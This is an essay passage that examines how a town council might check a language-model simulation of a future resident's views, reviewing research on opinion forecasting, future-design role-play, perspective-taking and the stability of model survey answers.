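In 2019, Pontus Strimling and three colleagues proposed a mechanism that might fill this gap for moral questions. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* reports their finding that positions gain ground when people can defend them with arguments about fairness and harm. Positions that rest on loyalty, authority, purity or religion may gain support for a while but lose it over time. Support for same-sex marriage grew quickly because the arguments for it are about fairness, whereas those against it are about authority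 and purity.

The theory assumes that nearly everyone responds to arguments about harm, fairness and liberty, but that only conservatives also respond to the other kinds. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives are each evenly split on a position that has the better fairness arguments, and everyone hears one argument from a random person. Of the 50 liberals who reject the position, 25 hear a case for it, and perhaps 5 of them switch. Of the 50 liberals who hold it, 25 hear a case against it, but they find that case less persuasive and only 2 switch. The position gains 3 liberals, while 5 conservatives switch in each direction, so 103 of the 200 people now hold it. In the next round, conservatives hear slightly more arguments for the position than against it, and they start to move too.

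The researchers measure a position's "argument advantage" by asking people which generic arguments could justify each side of an issue. The advantage is the share who pick the harm, fairness and liberty arguments for that position minus the share who pick them for the opposite side. People give similar answers whichever side they take. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, also found support for the persuasion step in an experiment with 375 participants and nine issues.

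Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, used the theory to make numerical forecasts and registered them before the next General Social Survey came out. As baselines, they used a projection of each question's past trend and a forecast of no change. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

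| Test | Argument theory | Past trend | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 from 2010, 63 questions, done afterwards | 4.5 | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| 2021 from 2018, 60 questions, registered in advance | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| The same without 14 questions linked to major events | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The registered forecast beat a forecast of "no change" by a small but statistically significant margin and tied with the trend. It got the direction of change right for 68% of the questions, compared with 60% for the trend. It did worst on subjects such as free speech for people who advocate military rule and the treatment of African Americans. Strimling and colleagues attribute these errors to the protests after George Floyd's murder and the attack on the US Capitol. The survey's change of method during the pandemic may also have contributed, since its response rate dropped from 60% to 17%.

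The last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the 14 questions after seeing the results. That is a fair way to find out why a forecast failed, but nobody could have known in 2018 which questions to leave out, and the council can't exclude the events of the 2040s.

*Global directions of change in moral norms* (Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 33 issues in 94 societies. The correlation between argument advantage and the rate of change was 0.63. Issues that moved quickly in the earlier part of the data also tended to move quickly in the later part, with a correlation of 0.66. So the same pressures seem to have operated in many places for several decades, which is about as much support as survey data can give the second premise.

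The one clear miss was on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. People's arguments favour equal rights, but support for them fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that growing numbers of migrants raised concerns about economic and social consequences, which the theory does not cover. This is a problem for forecasts of 2060, since circumstances will presumably change more in 34 years than they did during these surveys. No one had directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time. The theory also assumes that people hear arguments from one another. If people in the 2050s hear many of them from AI systems instead, the companies that train those systems may influence which side people hear more often.

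The theory is also hard to reconcile with Kiley and Vaisey's results, because it describes people changing their minds for good and they found that adults seldom do. Both could be right if persuasion mostly affects the young, or if it moves everyone so slowly and evenly that the panel method misses it. In the first case, the nurse's views will depend heavily on the arguments she hears when she is young, and in the second, on those she hears throughout her life.

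In any case, the theory would add little to a forecast about the sea wall. Residents can appeal to harm and fairness on behalf of the households that would have to move or those that might flood. When both sides have strong arguments, the theory predicts little change, so its forecast would be close to the results of a poll of the town today.

### Why 2060 is harder than 2036

Nobody can survey people born in 2045 as adults until 2063. Every adult of 2036, however, is already alive, and most are old enough to survey now. The table shows how quickly this changes for later years, assuming no migration and an adult population aged 18 to 77 with equal numbers at every age.

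| Share of the adult population | 2036 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Already adults in 2026 | 83% | 43% |
| Children in 2026 | 17% | 30% |
| Not yet born in 2026 | 0% | 27% |

A forecaster could survey the first group in 2026 and, if Kiley and Vaisey are right, expect most of its views to last. The children's views will be less settled, but surveying teenagers would provide some evidence. Only the last group cannot be surveyed at all. If a forecaster could say only that between 20% and 80% of that group will favour some policy, this 60-point range would widen a forecast for all adults by only about 16 points, because the group makes up 27% of them.

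But the nurse will be 30 in 2060 and belongs to that last group. A forecast for the whole town could be fairly accurate and still badly wrong about her generation.

The existing backtests haven't tested whether accuracy carries over from living people to unborn ones. A survey of adults can't include anyone born after the forecast's starting date unless the horizon is at least 18 years. Ghenis's longest test covered 14 years, and the other forecasts that researchers have scored against real survey answers covered less, so none included answers from people who were unborn at the start. These horizons were also shorter than the council's.

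A longer horizon can make the direction of change easier to predict, even as it makes the exact level harder to predict. Suppose support for a policy drifts upwards by 1 point a year, while events cause lasting shifts, up or down, of typically 3 points a year. After one year, the events usually outweigh the drift, and a forecast of "higher" is right about 63% of the time. After 25 years, the drift has added 25 points, while the events have typically moved opinion by only 15 (3 × √25) because many of them cancel out. A forecast of "higher" is now right about 95% of the time, but the typical error in the predicted percentage has grown from 3 points to 15.

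Strimling and colleagues make a similar argument, and their tests on past surveys are consistent with it. The theory's mean squared error was 26% lower than that of a "no change" prediction over two years and 56% lower over eight, although the theory's errors were larger over eight years. But the argument depends on the drift staying constant. If circumstances can weaken or reverse the drift, as they may have done for immigrants' rights, they have more time to do so over a longer horizon.

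### How well people forecast social change

Accurate forecasts of attitudes by social scientists would show the council that the task was feasible. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two forecasting tournaments on 12 American trends, including life satisfaction, support for each party, political polarisation and racial bias. In the first, 86 teams received about three years of data and forecast the next 12 months, starting in May 2020. In the second, 120 teams forecast six months.

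The organisers compared the teams with three simple statistical models: the historical average, a random walk and a straight line. In the first tournament, the average team was significantly better than all three on only one of the 12 trends. In the second, it was better on five. On eight of the trends in the first tournament, the teams were no more accurate than 802 members of the public who saw the same data. Simpler statistical methods did better than complicated ones, and the teams' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

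The pandemic made this an unusually hard year, and the teams may do better in quieter ones. Their errors in the first tournament were larger in the first six months than in the next six, because opinion jumped when the pandemic began and later started to return to normal. The difficulty of a forecast depends on what happens during the period as well as on its length. Strimling and colleagues' registered forecast over three years was also less accurate than their eight-year test on earlier data. A test over a calm decade therefore can't show how well a method would do over a turbulent one, and the council doesn't know which kind of decade to expect.

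There does not seem to be a comparable record of attitude forecasts over several decades. Any such record would have to be short, because only two full, non-overlapping 34-year periods fit in the time since Gallup's first polls. Even Strimling and colleagues' published forecasts, which run to 2030, will test a horizon of only about 12 years.

### When many questions make one test

Testing many questions in each period makes up for the small number of periods less than it seems to, because answers to different questions often move together. If a method predicts the direction of change correctly for 14 of 15 independent questions, the chance of doing at least that well by tossing coins is about 1 in 2,000. But if all 15 questions follow one liberalising trend, the method may have made only one good guess, which a coin toss would get right half the time.

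A standard formula gives the number of independent questions that would carry as much information:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between their results. With 60 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 60 ÷ 18.7, or about 3.2. Adding 540 questions would raise it only to 3.3.

Strimling and colleagues' 60 questions provide fewer than 60 independent tests because they fall into 21 narrow themes, several of which consist of nearly identical questions about different groups. Opinions on some themes also shift together, since the 14 questions the researchers set aside belong to four themes but reflect only two events. Adding countries has the same drawback if they are all becoming more secular at once.

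Reversals are more informative than trends because they separate methods that otherwise make the same predictions. If opinion keeps moving in the same direction on 45 of 50 questions and reverses on the other 5, a rule that extends every trend gets 90% right, while a model that also predicts three of the reversals gets 96%. Almost all the evidence for preferring the model comes from those three questions. Both methods get the 45 trend questions right, so those questions have a likelihood ratio of 1, in the terms of the earlier calculation, and give no reason to choose between the methods.

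Researchers could test models on periods in which trends stopped or reversed. They would also need to include periods of steady change, since otherwise a model that always predicts reversals would appear accurate.

### What climate models have

Climate scientists also make claims about 2060 that they cannot check yet, and many governments rely on them, partly because past projections have a good record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with what happened from each one's publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, four projected too much and three projected too little.

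The other part of the reason is physical theory, which allowed the researchers to find out why some projections had missed. A climate model takes an assumption about future emissions and works out how the planet will respond. Economists and voters can prove the first part wrong without casting any doubt on the second. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared how much warming each model produced for a given change in forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences add to the climate system:

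warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing, in watts per square metre, from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a model assumed that forcing would rise by 1.6 watts and projected 0.8 degrees of warming, but forcing rose by only 1.2 watts and the world warmed by 0.6 degrees. The projection was too high, but both pairs of figures imply 1.85 degrees of warming for a doubling. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

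The comparison also showed that some of the accurate projections were partly luck. Several models from the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new conditions immediately, ignoring the time oceans take to warm, which made the models too sensitive. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. The two errors roughly cancelled out, so the projected temperatures were about right. RealClimate (2019), a climate science website, nevertheless judges that the overall record should increase confidence that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons".

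With attitudes, it is much harder to tell whether a forecast was right for the right reasons. If a language model correctly predicts that 60% of Americans will support something in 2030, two errors may also have cancelled out, and no agreed equation would reveal them. There is also no agreed unit for the forces acting on opinion, so nobody can say how much a pandemic, a court ruling or a series of floods should have changed it.

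Cohort replacement provides part of what physics provides, because the effects of births and deaths on a population can be calculated reliably. Strimling's theory comes closer, because it uses a measured input to predict how fast opinion will change, and its errors help identify what it left out. A third candidate is modernisation theory, associated with the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, which holds that prosperity shifts people's values from material security towards self-expression. However, Strimling and colleagues note that nobody seems to have used it to explain why opinion changes faster on some issues than on others.

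None of these theories is as reliable over time as physics. Carbon dioxide will absorb heat in 2060 as it did in 1970, but by then people may find different arguments persuasive. The town's choice may also shape what its residents come to prefer, whereas a government's choice of policy doesn't change the physics of the climate. Even a good theory of opinion would support a language model's forecasts only if somebody showed that the model's answers follow the theory. To check this, one could change the conditions in the prompt and see whether the forecasts change as the theory predicts. This would be a better test than asking whether the nurse's story sounds plausible.

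### When a rough forecast is enough

An optimist can accept all of this and reply that the council doesn't need predictions as reliable as those of physics, because many useful claims are coarse. A forecaster may not know whether 65% or 85% of Americans will accept same-sex relations in 2060, but could still be confident that the figure will exceed the 11% of 1973. Cohort replacement limits how far opinion is likely to move, moral change has gone in a fairly consistent direction across societies, and people will still need dry houses.

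How much this helps depends on the margin. Strimling and colleagues' forecasts were typically off by 4.5 points over eight years in one test and 5.4 points over three years in the other. If errors grow with the square root of time, as in the example of drift and events, typical errors over 34 years would be about 9 points based on the first test and 18 based on the second. Suppose 80% of the town's residents now favour moving the streets. Opinion would have to shift by 30 points to remove that majority, which is possible but unusually large by either estimate. If 52% favour the move, a shift of 2 points would be enough, and a forecast of which side will have the majority in 2060 would be little better than a coin toss.

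These error estimates favour the optimistic view. They come from national opinion on moral issues, and applying them to a town's flood defences over 34 years assumes much of what the transfer argument is supposed to prove. They also cover the whole adult population, so they understate the uncertainty about the nurse's generation.

Even where the reply succeeds, it gives little reason to rely on the simulated nurse, because a poll of the town would already reveal an 80% majority. A language model could add the most in close cases, but coarse regularities help least there.

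## Agreement with humans who play future people

The council could also test its simulation by asking some residents to speak as people of 2060, putting the same questions to them and to the simulated nurse, and counting how often the answers match. Several Japanese towns already ask residents to speak as future people.

### Future design and the town of Yahaba

The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and colleagues began developing future design, the method behind Maruyama's project, in Japan in the early 2010s. Saijo (2025) reviews a decade of results in *Future design*. The method is a response to markets and elections neglecting the unborn, who can neither buy anything nor vote. Participants act as an imaginary future generation. They imagine living in a year such as 2060 at their current age, describe life then, write a history of how society got there, and advise people in the present.

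In 2015, the town of Yahaba in northern Japan had some residents play future people, after the national government asked municipalities for a vision of 2060. Researchers sorted residents into four groups of five or six, according to a 2018 account by Keiichiro Kobayashi, an economist at the research institute RIETI. Two groups discussed the town's future as present residents. The other two discussed it as people of 2060 and wore festival coats to help them into the role.

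The present-day groups mostly projected current problems, such as a shortage of nursing homes, into the future. The groups playing people from 2060 built on the town's strengths. For example, they proposed turning Mount Nansho into a nature park dedicated to the author Kenji Miyazawa, who had found inspiration there for a famous novel. In a later session on the water supply, the same residents proposed raising water rates, and the town then did so. Six months after the first exercise, people from the 2060 groups told interviewers that they still sometimes thought about the present and the future together, and enjoyed it.

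### What the experiments measure

*Futurability, Survivability, and the Non‐Steady State in the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma* (Saijo, 2024) describes the first laboratory test. Three participants form a generation and have up to ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. Option A pays them $36 and option B pays $27. If they choose A, both amounts fall by $9 for the next generation, to $27 and $18. If they choose B, the next generation gets the same choice. If they split the money equally, choosing B costs each member $3.

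In one version of the experiment, the researchers picked one of the three participants at random to negotiate on behalf of the next generation. The table shows how often people chose the sustainable option in this experiment and in three later ones from Saijo's review.

| Experiment | What the researchers added | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First laboratory test | One of three members speaks for the next generation | 28% | 60% |
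| Dhaka, Bangladesh | The same | about 30% | about 30% |
| Dhaka, modified | All three first choose as the next generation, then as themselves | about 30% | over 80% |
| Nepal | The group's reasons are public and kept for later generations | 64% | 85% |

Nobody in the Nepalese experiment had to play a future person, yet participants' choices moved in the same direction. People can evidently become more generous towards later generations without learning anything about what those generations want.

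The role-players didn't need to learn anyone's preferences either, because the experimenters built the game so that the next generation prefers more money. The game measures how much people will give up for others whose preference everyone already knows. By contrast, the council may be willing to make a sacrifice for the nurse, but it doesn't know whether she would prefer the wall or the move.

Workshops on real topics do involve this kind of uncertainty, but researchers score them on other things. *Compatible effects of adopting imaginary future generations and systems thinking* (Hara, Fuchigami and colleagues, 2024) describes five workshops in which 26 company employees and students discussed society in 2050, first as themselves and later as an imaginary future generation. The researchers analysed what the groups talked about and how participants rated their own thinking in questionnaires.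 Participants raised new issues in the future role, but some of the change may have come from practice, since everyone had already discussed the same topics once.

In *What do people say when they become "future people"?*, Hiromitsu, Kitakaji and colleagues (2020) studied 30 people who discussed Yahaba's next plan for an hour as themselves and then for an hour as residents of 2048. In the second hour, they showed more interest in the basic needs that all generations share, which Kavka thought we could know without asking anybody.

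### From agreement to fidelity

None of this is a criticism of future design, whose purpose is to change decisions made today. It becomes a problem only when someone uses the role-players as a standard for judging a model. The argument would go like this:

1. What role-players say is a fair guide to what people in 2060 will want.
2. The model's answers agree with the role-players' answers.
3. So the model's answers are a fair guide to what people in 2060 will want.

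The conclusion may be false even if both premises are true. Suppose role-players match the real people of 2060 on 70% of yes-or-no questions, and the model matches the role-players on 80%. If the model differs from the role-players only where they are wrong, it will match the real people on 90% of the questions. If it differs only where they are right, it will match the real people on 50%, which is no better than chance.

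Nobody can yet check how well role-players represent the preferences of people living in 2060. But psychologists and forecasters have tested how well people can stand in for others by comparing their responses with those others' real answers or decisions.

### Imagining another person's views

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments on whether trying to see things from another person's point of view helps people understand that person better. Participants judged, among other things, strangers' emotions from their faces, whether someone was lying, and what their own partners liked. Trying to take the other person's perspective did not consistently improve accuracy and, if anything, slightly reduced it. When the researchers described such tests to 336 people, 68% predicted that it would improve accuracy.

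The last experiment involved 104 couples. In each couple, one partner predicted on a seven-point scale how much the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion. One group used whatever strategy they liked. A second group first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that person. A third group first spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

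| Strategy | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right | Average error, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | 4.9 | 12.6 | 1.46 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 | 1.71 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 | 0.88 |

Some couples discussed only half of the statements, and their predictions improved only on that half. The statements were deliberately unrelated, so a conversation about connected topics might help more widely. But the people role-playing 2060 can't talk to the nurse, and imagining her day is the strategy that did worst.

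Eyal and colleagues distinguish reducing a bias from becoming more accurate. Perspective-taking can make people rely less on their own opinions, but whatever they use instead may be no better. The researchers cite a 1987 study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately by assuming that their spouses agreed with them. Something similar may be true of forecasts, because opinion on many subjects changes slowly. A resident who gives her own present view may be closer to the average view in 2060 than one who tries hard to sound like someone from 2060.

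People born decades apart differ more than spouses do, so role-players have more to gain from setting their own views aside when they play future people. But doing so helps only if they then adjust their answers in the right direction and by about the right amount.

Relatives who make medical decisions for unconscious patients face a similar task, since doctors ask them to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) combines 16 studies in which patients made choices about hypothetical treatments and their relatives or chosen representatives separately predicted those choices. Across 2,595 pairs, the predictions were correct 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen the representative, or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

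Some of the errors may not be the representatives' fault, because people don't always give the same answer twice. The couples, unlike the representatives, benefited from discussion, possibly because they had talked about the exact statements minutes earlier. A general conversation about end-of-life care may not cover a particular treatment. In any case, a daughter who has known her father for 50 years is far better able to speak for him than a resident of 2026 is to speak for a stranger born in 2030.

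### When role-play does forecast well

Research on conflicts provides better evidence for role-play. *Role Playing* (Armstrong, 2001) reviews studies of five real situations. Role-players predicted the actual decision in 56% of 143 attempts, while experts using unaided judgement did so in 16% of 172.

*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) extended this to eight conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a corporate takeover and a 1975 confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Green disguised the details and excluded anyone who recognised a case. Students acted out the parties' roles, and their decision served as the forecast.

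| Method | Forecasts correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 28% |
| Students' unaided judgement | 31% |
| Game theorists | 31% |
| Students acting out the conflict | 62% |

Role-play was more accurate than the other methods in all eight conflicts. Researchers might have picked surprising conflicts that happened to make the experts look bad, so Green compared the four that game theorists found easiest with the four they found hardest. Role-play's errors were lower than the game theorists' by a similar amount in both sets, 49% and 45%.

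Acting out the roles seems to be essential for accuracy. In *Role Thinking*, students and naval postgraduates tried to predict the decisions in nine conflicts by thinking as each party would, without acting anything out. The students were right 33% of the time and the postgraduates 31%, while guessing would have been right 28% of the time. When groups of students took the roles and interacted with one another, 60% of their decisions matched the real ones.

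People can predict what others will do by playing them, even others who live in a different country and decade. In the Euphrates case, nine of the ten role-play forecasts were correct. The students presumably needed to feel the pressure of a situation in which one country had built a dam and the other depended on the river, and didn't need much insight into the tastes of Iraqi and Syrian leaders.

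Armstrong concludes that role-play works best when two parties are in conflict, interact directly and face a large change. It is less useful when many parties are involved. From 1908, students at Washington and Lee University staged mock conventions to predict whom an American party would nominate for president. In the 12 contests between 1936 and 1984 for which polls existed, the conventions and the polls each picked the right candidate eight times.

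### What carries over to 2060

| What helps role-play | Conflict studies | Residents playing people of 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| A few parties with opposing aims | Present | Usually missing, since the players speak for the same side |
| Interaction like that of the real parties | Present | Uncertain, since nobody knows who will negotiate with whom |
| An accurate description of the situation | Researchers could write one from records and interviews | The description is itself a forecast |
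| Players who somewhat resemble the people they play | Loosely met, and apparently not critical | They may share the town and the job, but not the upbringing |
| A large change outside experts' experience | Often present | Present |

Only one of the conditions, a large change, clearly holds for 2060. The most serious gap is probably the lack of an accurate description, because role-players can respond realistically to a situation only if someone describes it correctly.

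The difference in upbringing may matter more here than it did in the conflicts. According to Saijo, organisers tell participants to imagine travelling to the future in a time machine at their present age, not to represent a future generation. A 30-year-old who does this in 2026 grew up in the 2000s and 2010s, whereas the nurse will grow up in the 2030s and 2040s. If most people keep the views they form when young, as Kiley and Vaisey's results suggest, the participant lacks the experiences that would most shape the nurse's opinions.

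Armstrong notes that players can act either as they themselves would in the role or as they think the real person would, and that the choice can change the outcome considerably. Nobody knows which approach forecasts better. He advises running sessions of both kinds and having less confidence if they disagree. The council could do this cheaply. If residents who travel to 2060 as themselves favour the wall, while residents who imitate a person born in 2030 favour the move, then "agreement with role-players" is not a single test, because the result depends on which group the simulation is compared with.

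Role-play might still help with the narrower question of how future residents would settle a dispute. Suppose that by 2060 the households behind the wall and those outside it disagree about who should pay to raise it. Two groups of today's residents could act out that dispute. If the council had guessed the circumstances correctly, their settlement might be a reasonable forecast of the real one, though it would not show whether the nurse wished the town had never built the wall.

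### A shared picture of the future

The argument from agreement has a further weakness, which would remain even if role-players were often right. People who play the residents of 2060 draw on the news, government plans, novels and films. Language models learn from much of the same material, and from what people like the role-players have written about it. If both have absorbed the idea that people in 2060 will be greener and more communal, they will agree about this whether or not it is true. (Two language models can share errors in the same way.)

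The organisers may unintentionally strengthen the effect. Before the session that Hiromitsu and colleagues studied, officials briefed participants on the town's finances, population ageing and climate change. If a council gave its residents such a briefing and added the same documents to the model's prompt, the residents and the model would probably agree more, but the council would have no more evidence about 2060 than the documents contain.

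Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and popular ideas about the future suggest answers to 70 of them. The role-players give those answers and guess at random on the other 30. A model that does the same will agree with the role-players on about 85 questions (70 + 15), however accurate the popular ideas turn out to be.

Suppose that the popular answer is right for only 42 of the 70 questions, and that another model answers all 100 correctly. It would agree with the role-players on those 42 and on about half of the remaining 30, or about 57 in total. With a pass mark of 80, the council would accept the model that repeats popular ideas and reject the one that is always right.

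In terms of the earlier calculation, this check would have a likelihood ratio below 1, so a pass would be evidence against the model. A real case would be less extreme, since no model is always right and popular ideas about the future are sometimes good. A failure is also hard to interpret. Failing an ordinary lenient check is a reason to reject a simulation, but a model might fail this one because it accounts for something the role-players missed.

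Agreement between the human players and the model would be stronger evidence if they drew on different sources. Residents who remember how their neighbours behaved after the last flood have information that may never have appeared in a training text. If the residents worked only from such memories, and the model only from surveys taken in other towns, any match would be less likely to come from a picture of future people that they already shared. A researcher would have to arrange this deliberately, and both would still have evidence only about people who are already alive.

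### The present in the voice of the future

Writers in futures studies, the field concerned with how people think about possible futures, made a similar complaint about human role-players. In 1993, Allen Tough wrote a letter to the present from future generations. To find out what those generations needed, he imagined five people living several decades later on four continents, and also asked students around the world to play the part. The letter made seven recommendations, among them a sustainable environment and the elimination of nuclear and biological weapons. Kevin Jae, an independent scholar, objects that Tough assumed future people would want what people wanted in the 1990s, and argues that imaginary future generations can make the same mistake.

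Yahaba's nature park illustrates the worry. The residents who proposed it spoke as people of 2060, but they were honouring Miyazawa, an author people in the town admire today. Their descendants may not share that admiration.

Misjudging what future people will want can have much worse consequences than a badly named park. Jae quotes John Gibson, a Canadian member of parliament who in 1947 supported repealing a law against Chinese immigration but told colleagues that they owed it to later generations to keep Canada white. He was speaking for people who are now alive, a great many of whom would be appalled by that view.

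Jae also claims that no advance in knowledge will ever let us see into the minds of the unborn. This goes too far if it means that all guesses about them are equally bad. Tough's recommendations may well hold up, since people in the 2030s will probably still want to avoid being killed by nuclear weapons. The criticism is strongest where values change, which is also where a council would most like to consult somebody from the future.

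Defenders of future design reasonably reply that they aren't trying to predict anything. Kobayashi describes the method as imagining a desirable future from the standpoint of future generations, and says that this is not a forecast. The method is meant to address the neglect of future generations. A town that raises its water rates because residents spent an evening imagining they lived in 2060 may have made a better decision even if they got the details of 2060 wrong.

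But if role-players aren't supposed to be accurate about future people, a model's agreement with them can't show that the model is accurate. At most, it shows that the model can make the same kind of contribution as role-players, which might be useful for other purposes.

Kobayashi also worries that a government ministry for the future might not act in future people's true interests, because people living now would staff it. He suggests that taking on the role might solve this by changing the staff's own preferences, as the experiments seem to show. That is possible, but the experiments show only that people's choices change. Someone can sincerely adopt the outlook of 2060 as they imagine it and still be wrong about what people in 2060 will want.

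### A comparison that nobody seems to have made

No published study appears to have directly measured how closely a language model's answers agree with those of people playing a future generation.

The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of role-play. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared human and simulated players in a war game about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest. The simulated players' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them talk to one another or only asked for a decision, and they did not reflect the backgrounds and preferences of individual players. Their conversations contained little real interaction, which seems to be what makes human role-play accurate. Newer models may do better than these 2024 ones, although Jang and colleagues' simulated citizens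 in 2026 also changed their views about as much without hearing one another's arguments as they did after hearing them.

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried simulated stakeholders in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Their tool transcribed the discussion as it happened and generated comments on behalf of affected people who were absent. Participants and facilitators found that it started new discussions and raised points they hadn't considered, but that some comments were too general. These responses are evidence that the tool was useful. Because the absent people were alive, a follow-up could ask them whether it had represented them correctly.

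Comparing a model with role-players of 2060 would be easy, but a high score would leave the main question open. To separate accuracy from shared assumptions, a researcher could include role-players in a backtest. One possible design borrows from Green:

1. Choose a country with surveys from about 2000 and 2020, and describe it as it was in 2000 under an invented name.
2. Assign participants at random to answer as themselves, to predict the 2020 results, or to play the country's residents in 2020 after a group discussion.
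3. Exclude participants who recognise the country.
4. Put the same questions to a language model whose training text ends in 2000.
5. Score everyone against the real 2020 survey and against a forecast of "no change since 2000".

This would show whether role-play is more accurate than ordinary prediction, and whether either beats the baseline. The researcher could then measure how often a model agrees with the role-players on the questions they got right and on those they got wrong. In the example with 100 questions, the model that repeats popular ideas would agree with them on about 87% of the questions they got right and 83% of those they got wrong. The model that is always right would agree with them on all the questions they got right and none of those they got wrong. A model that agrees with the role-players almost as often when they are wrong as when they are right probably relies on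 the same assumptions.

The participants would be the weak point because they have lived through the years in question. Even if a disguise hid the country, they would still remember smartphones and the pandemic. Records of role-plays done before those years would avoid this problem. In the early 1990s, Tough's students spoke for people living several decades later, and some of those decades have now passed. But the students left messages and recommendations, which are hard to score against a survey.

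Today's organisers could ask their imaginary future generations some ordinary survey questions and record a model's answers to the same questions on the same day. Later researchers could then check both sets of answers against those of real people. The people of Yahaba who spoke as residents of 2048 can be compared with the real residents in 22 years.

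## Agreement between models and stability under rewording

The council can also run a check without involving other people, by asking the same model about the sea wall many times, rewording the question, and trying several companies' models. If the simulated nurse favours moving the streets every time, the agreement probably isn't an accident, but the cause could be either something about the nurses of 2060 or something the models have in common.

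### Three kinds of stability

| Kind of stability | What a failure shows | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same model gives the same answer again | A single answer is partly chance | The model may repeat a mistake |
| The same model gives the same answer in other words | The answer depends on phrasing that shouldn't matter | The mistake may survive every phrasing |
| Different models give the same answer | At least one model is wrong | All the models may be wrong together |

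Disagreement between forecasts reveals error even though nobody knows the truth. Suppose one model forecasts that 35% of the town's nurses in 2060 will favour the move and another forecasts 65%. Whatever the nurses turn out to think, at least one forecast is wrong by 15 points or more. If two forecasts of the same figure differ by *d* points, at least one is wrong by *d*/2 or more. The same applies to one model's answers to two wordings of a question, if the wordings mean the same thing.

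Passing these checks does not guarantee that a forecaster is accurate. A program that printed "62%" for every question would be perfectly stable, and ten copies of it would agree. Stability is therefore a lenient check in the sense of the earlier calculation, because most accurate forecasters would pass it, but so would many inaccurate ones.

### Asking the same model again

*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) analysed forecasts collected from language models almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. GPT-4o's forecast of the share of voters with a favourable opinion of Donald Trump never changed. Its forecast for Kamala Harris averaged well above 80%, while polls showed Americans about evenly divided on her.

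Giving the same answer every time isn't always a sign of accuracy, either. If 60% of nurses in 2060 will favour the move, an accurate simulation of individual nurses should favour the wall about 40% of the time. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), a study of models as survey respondents, takes 0.78 as the typical correlation between people's answers on two occasions, which gives a rough ceiling on how consistent a realistic simulated person should be.

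Simulated individuals vary too little. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* had GPT-4o mini answer 84 policy questions as a member of each of 20 demographic groups, repeating each question 20 times per group. The answers were much more uniform than those of real people. Asking the model directly what percentage of the group would choose each option came closer to the survey results than simulating individuals did in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group.

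Asking a model the same question repeatedly can still help identify which of its answers to doubt. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that, on reasoning problems, the share of attempts that reach the same answer can be a good guide to whether that answer is right. But a model also repeats its own errors, so taking its most common answer has limited benefit.

### Asking in other words

*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reviews research which found that models' survey answers depend strongly on the order and labelling of the options, and change with rewordings that don't affect people's answers. Models can also be too stable. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) describes an experiment by Schröder and colleagues in which small edits changed the meaning of moral scenarios. People changed their judgements, but the models gave nearly the same ratings as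 before.

A useful test therefore needs both kinds of edit. Listing the move before the wall should not affect the nurse's answer, but doubling the price of the wall probably should.

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested a seemingly harmless change in framing. Four models answered 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 combinations of language and country, giving 21,008 responses. One prompt requested a persona ("Answer as if you are from Kenya"), and another requested a forecast ("How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?"). The table shows the average distance between a model's answer and the real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

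| Model | Question in English, no country | Persona | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Each model chose one answer, and the researchers compared it with the full spread of human answers, so even the best choice would usually leave a gap. The forecast prompt did better than the persona prompt for three of the four models, and in all 13 combinations for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Both prompts name the same country and add nothing else, so the difference comes from the framing alone. Wedgwood and colleagues may have underestimated this difference, because every prompt, including the forecast, ended by telling the model to pick the option closest to its own view if it was unsure.

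The improvement was greatest in places such as Jordan, Egypt and India, where values differ from those of English-speaking countries in several obvious ways. It was small for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's forecasts for those three were further from the survey than its answers to the plain English question. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that models handle large, familiar contrasts better than fine distinctions. That is discouraging for the council, because a nurse of 2060 may differ from a nurse of 2026 in a few ways that no stereotype describes.

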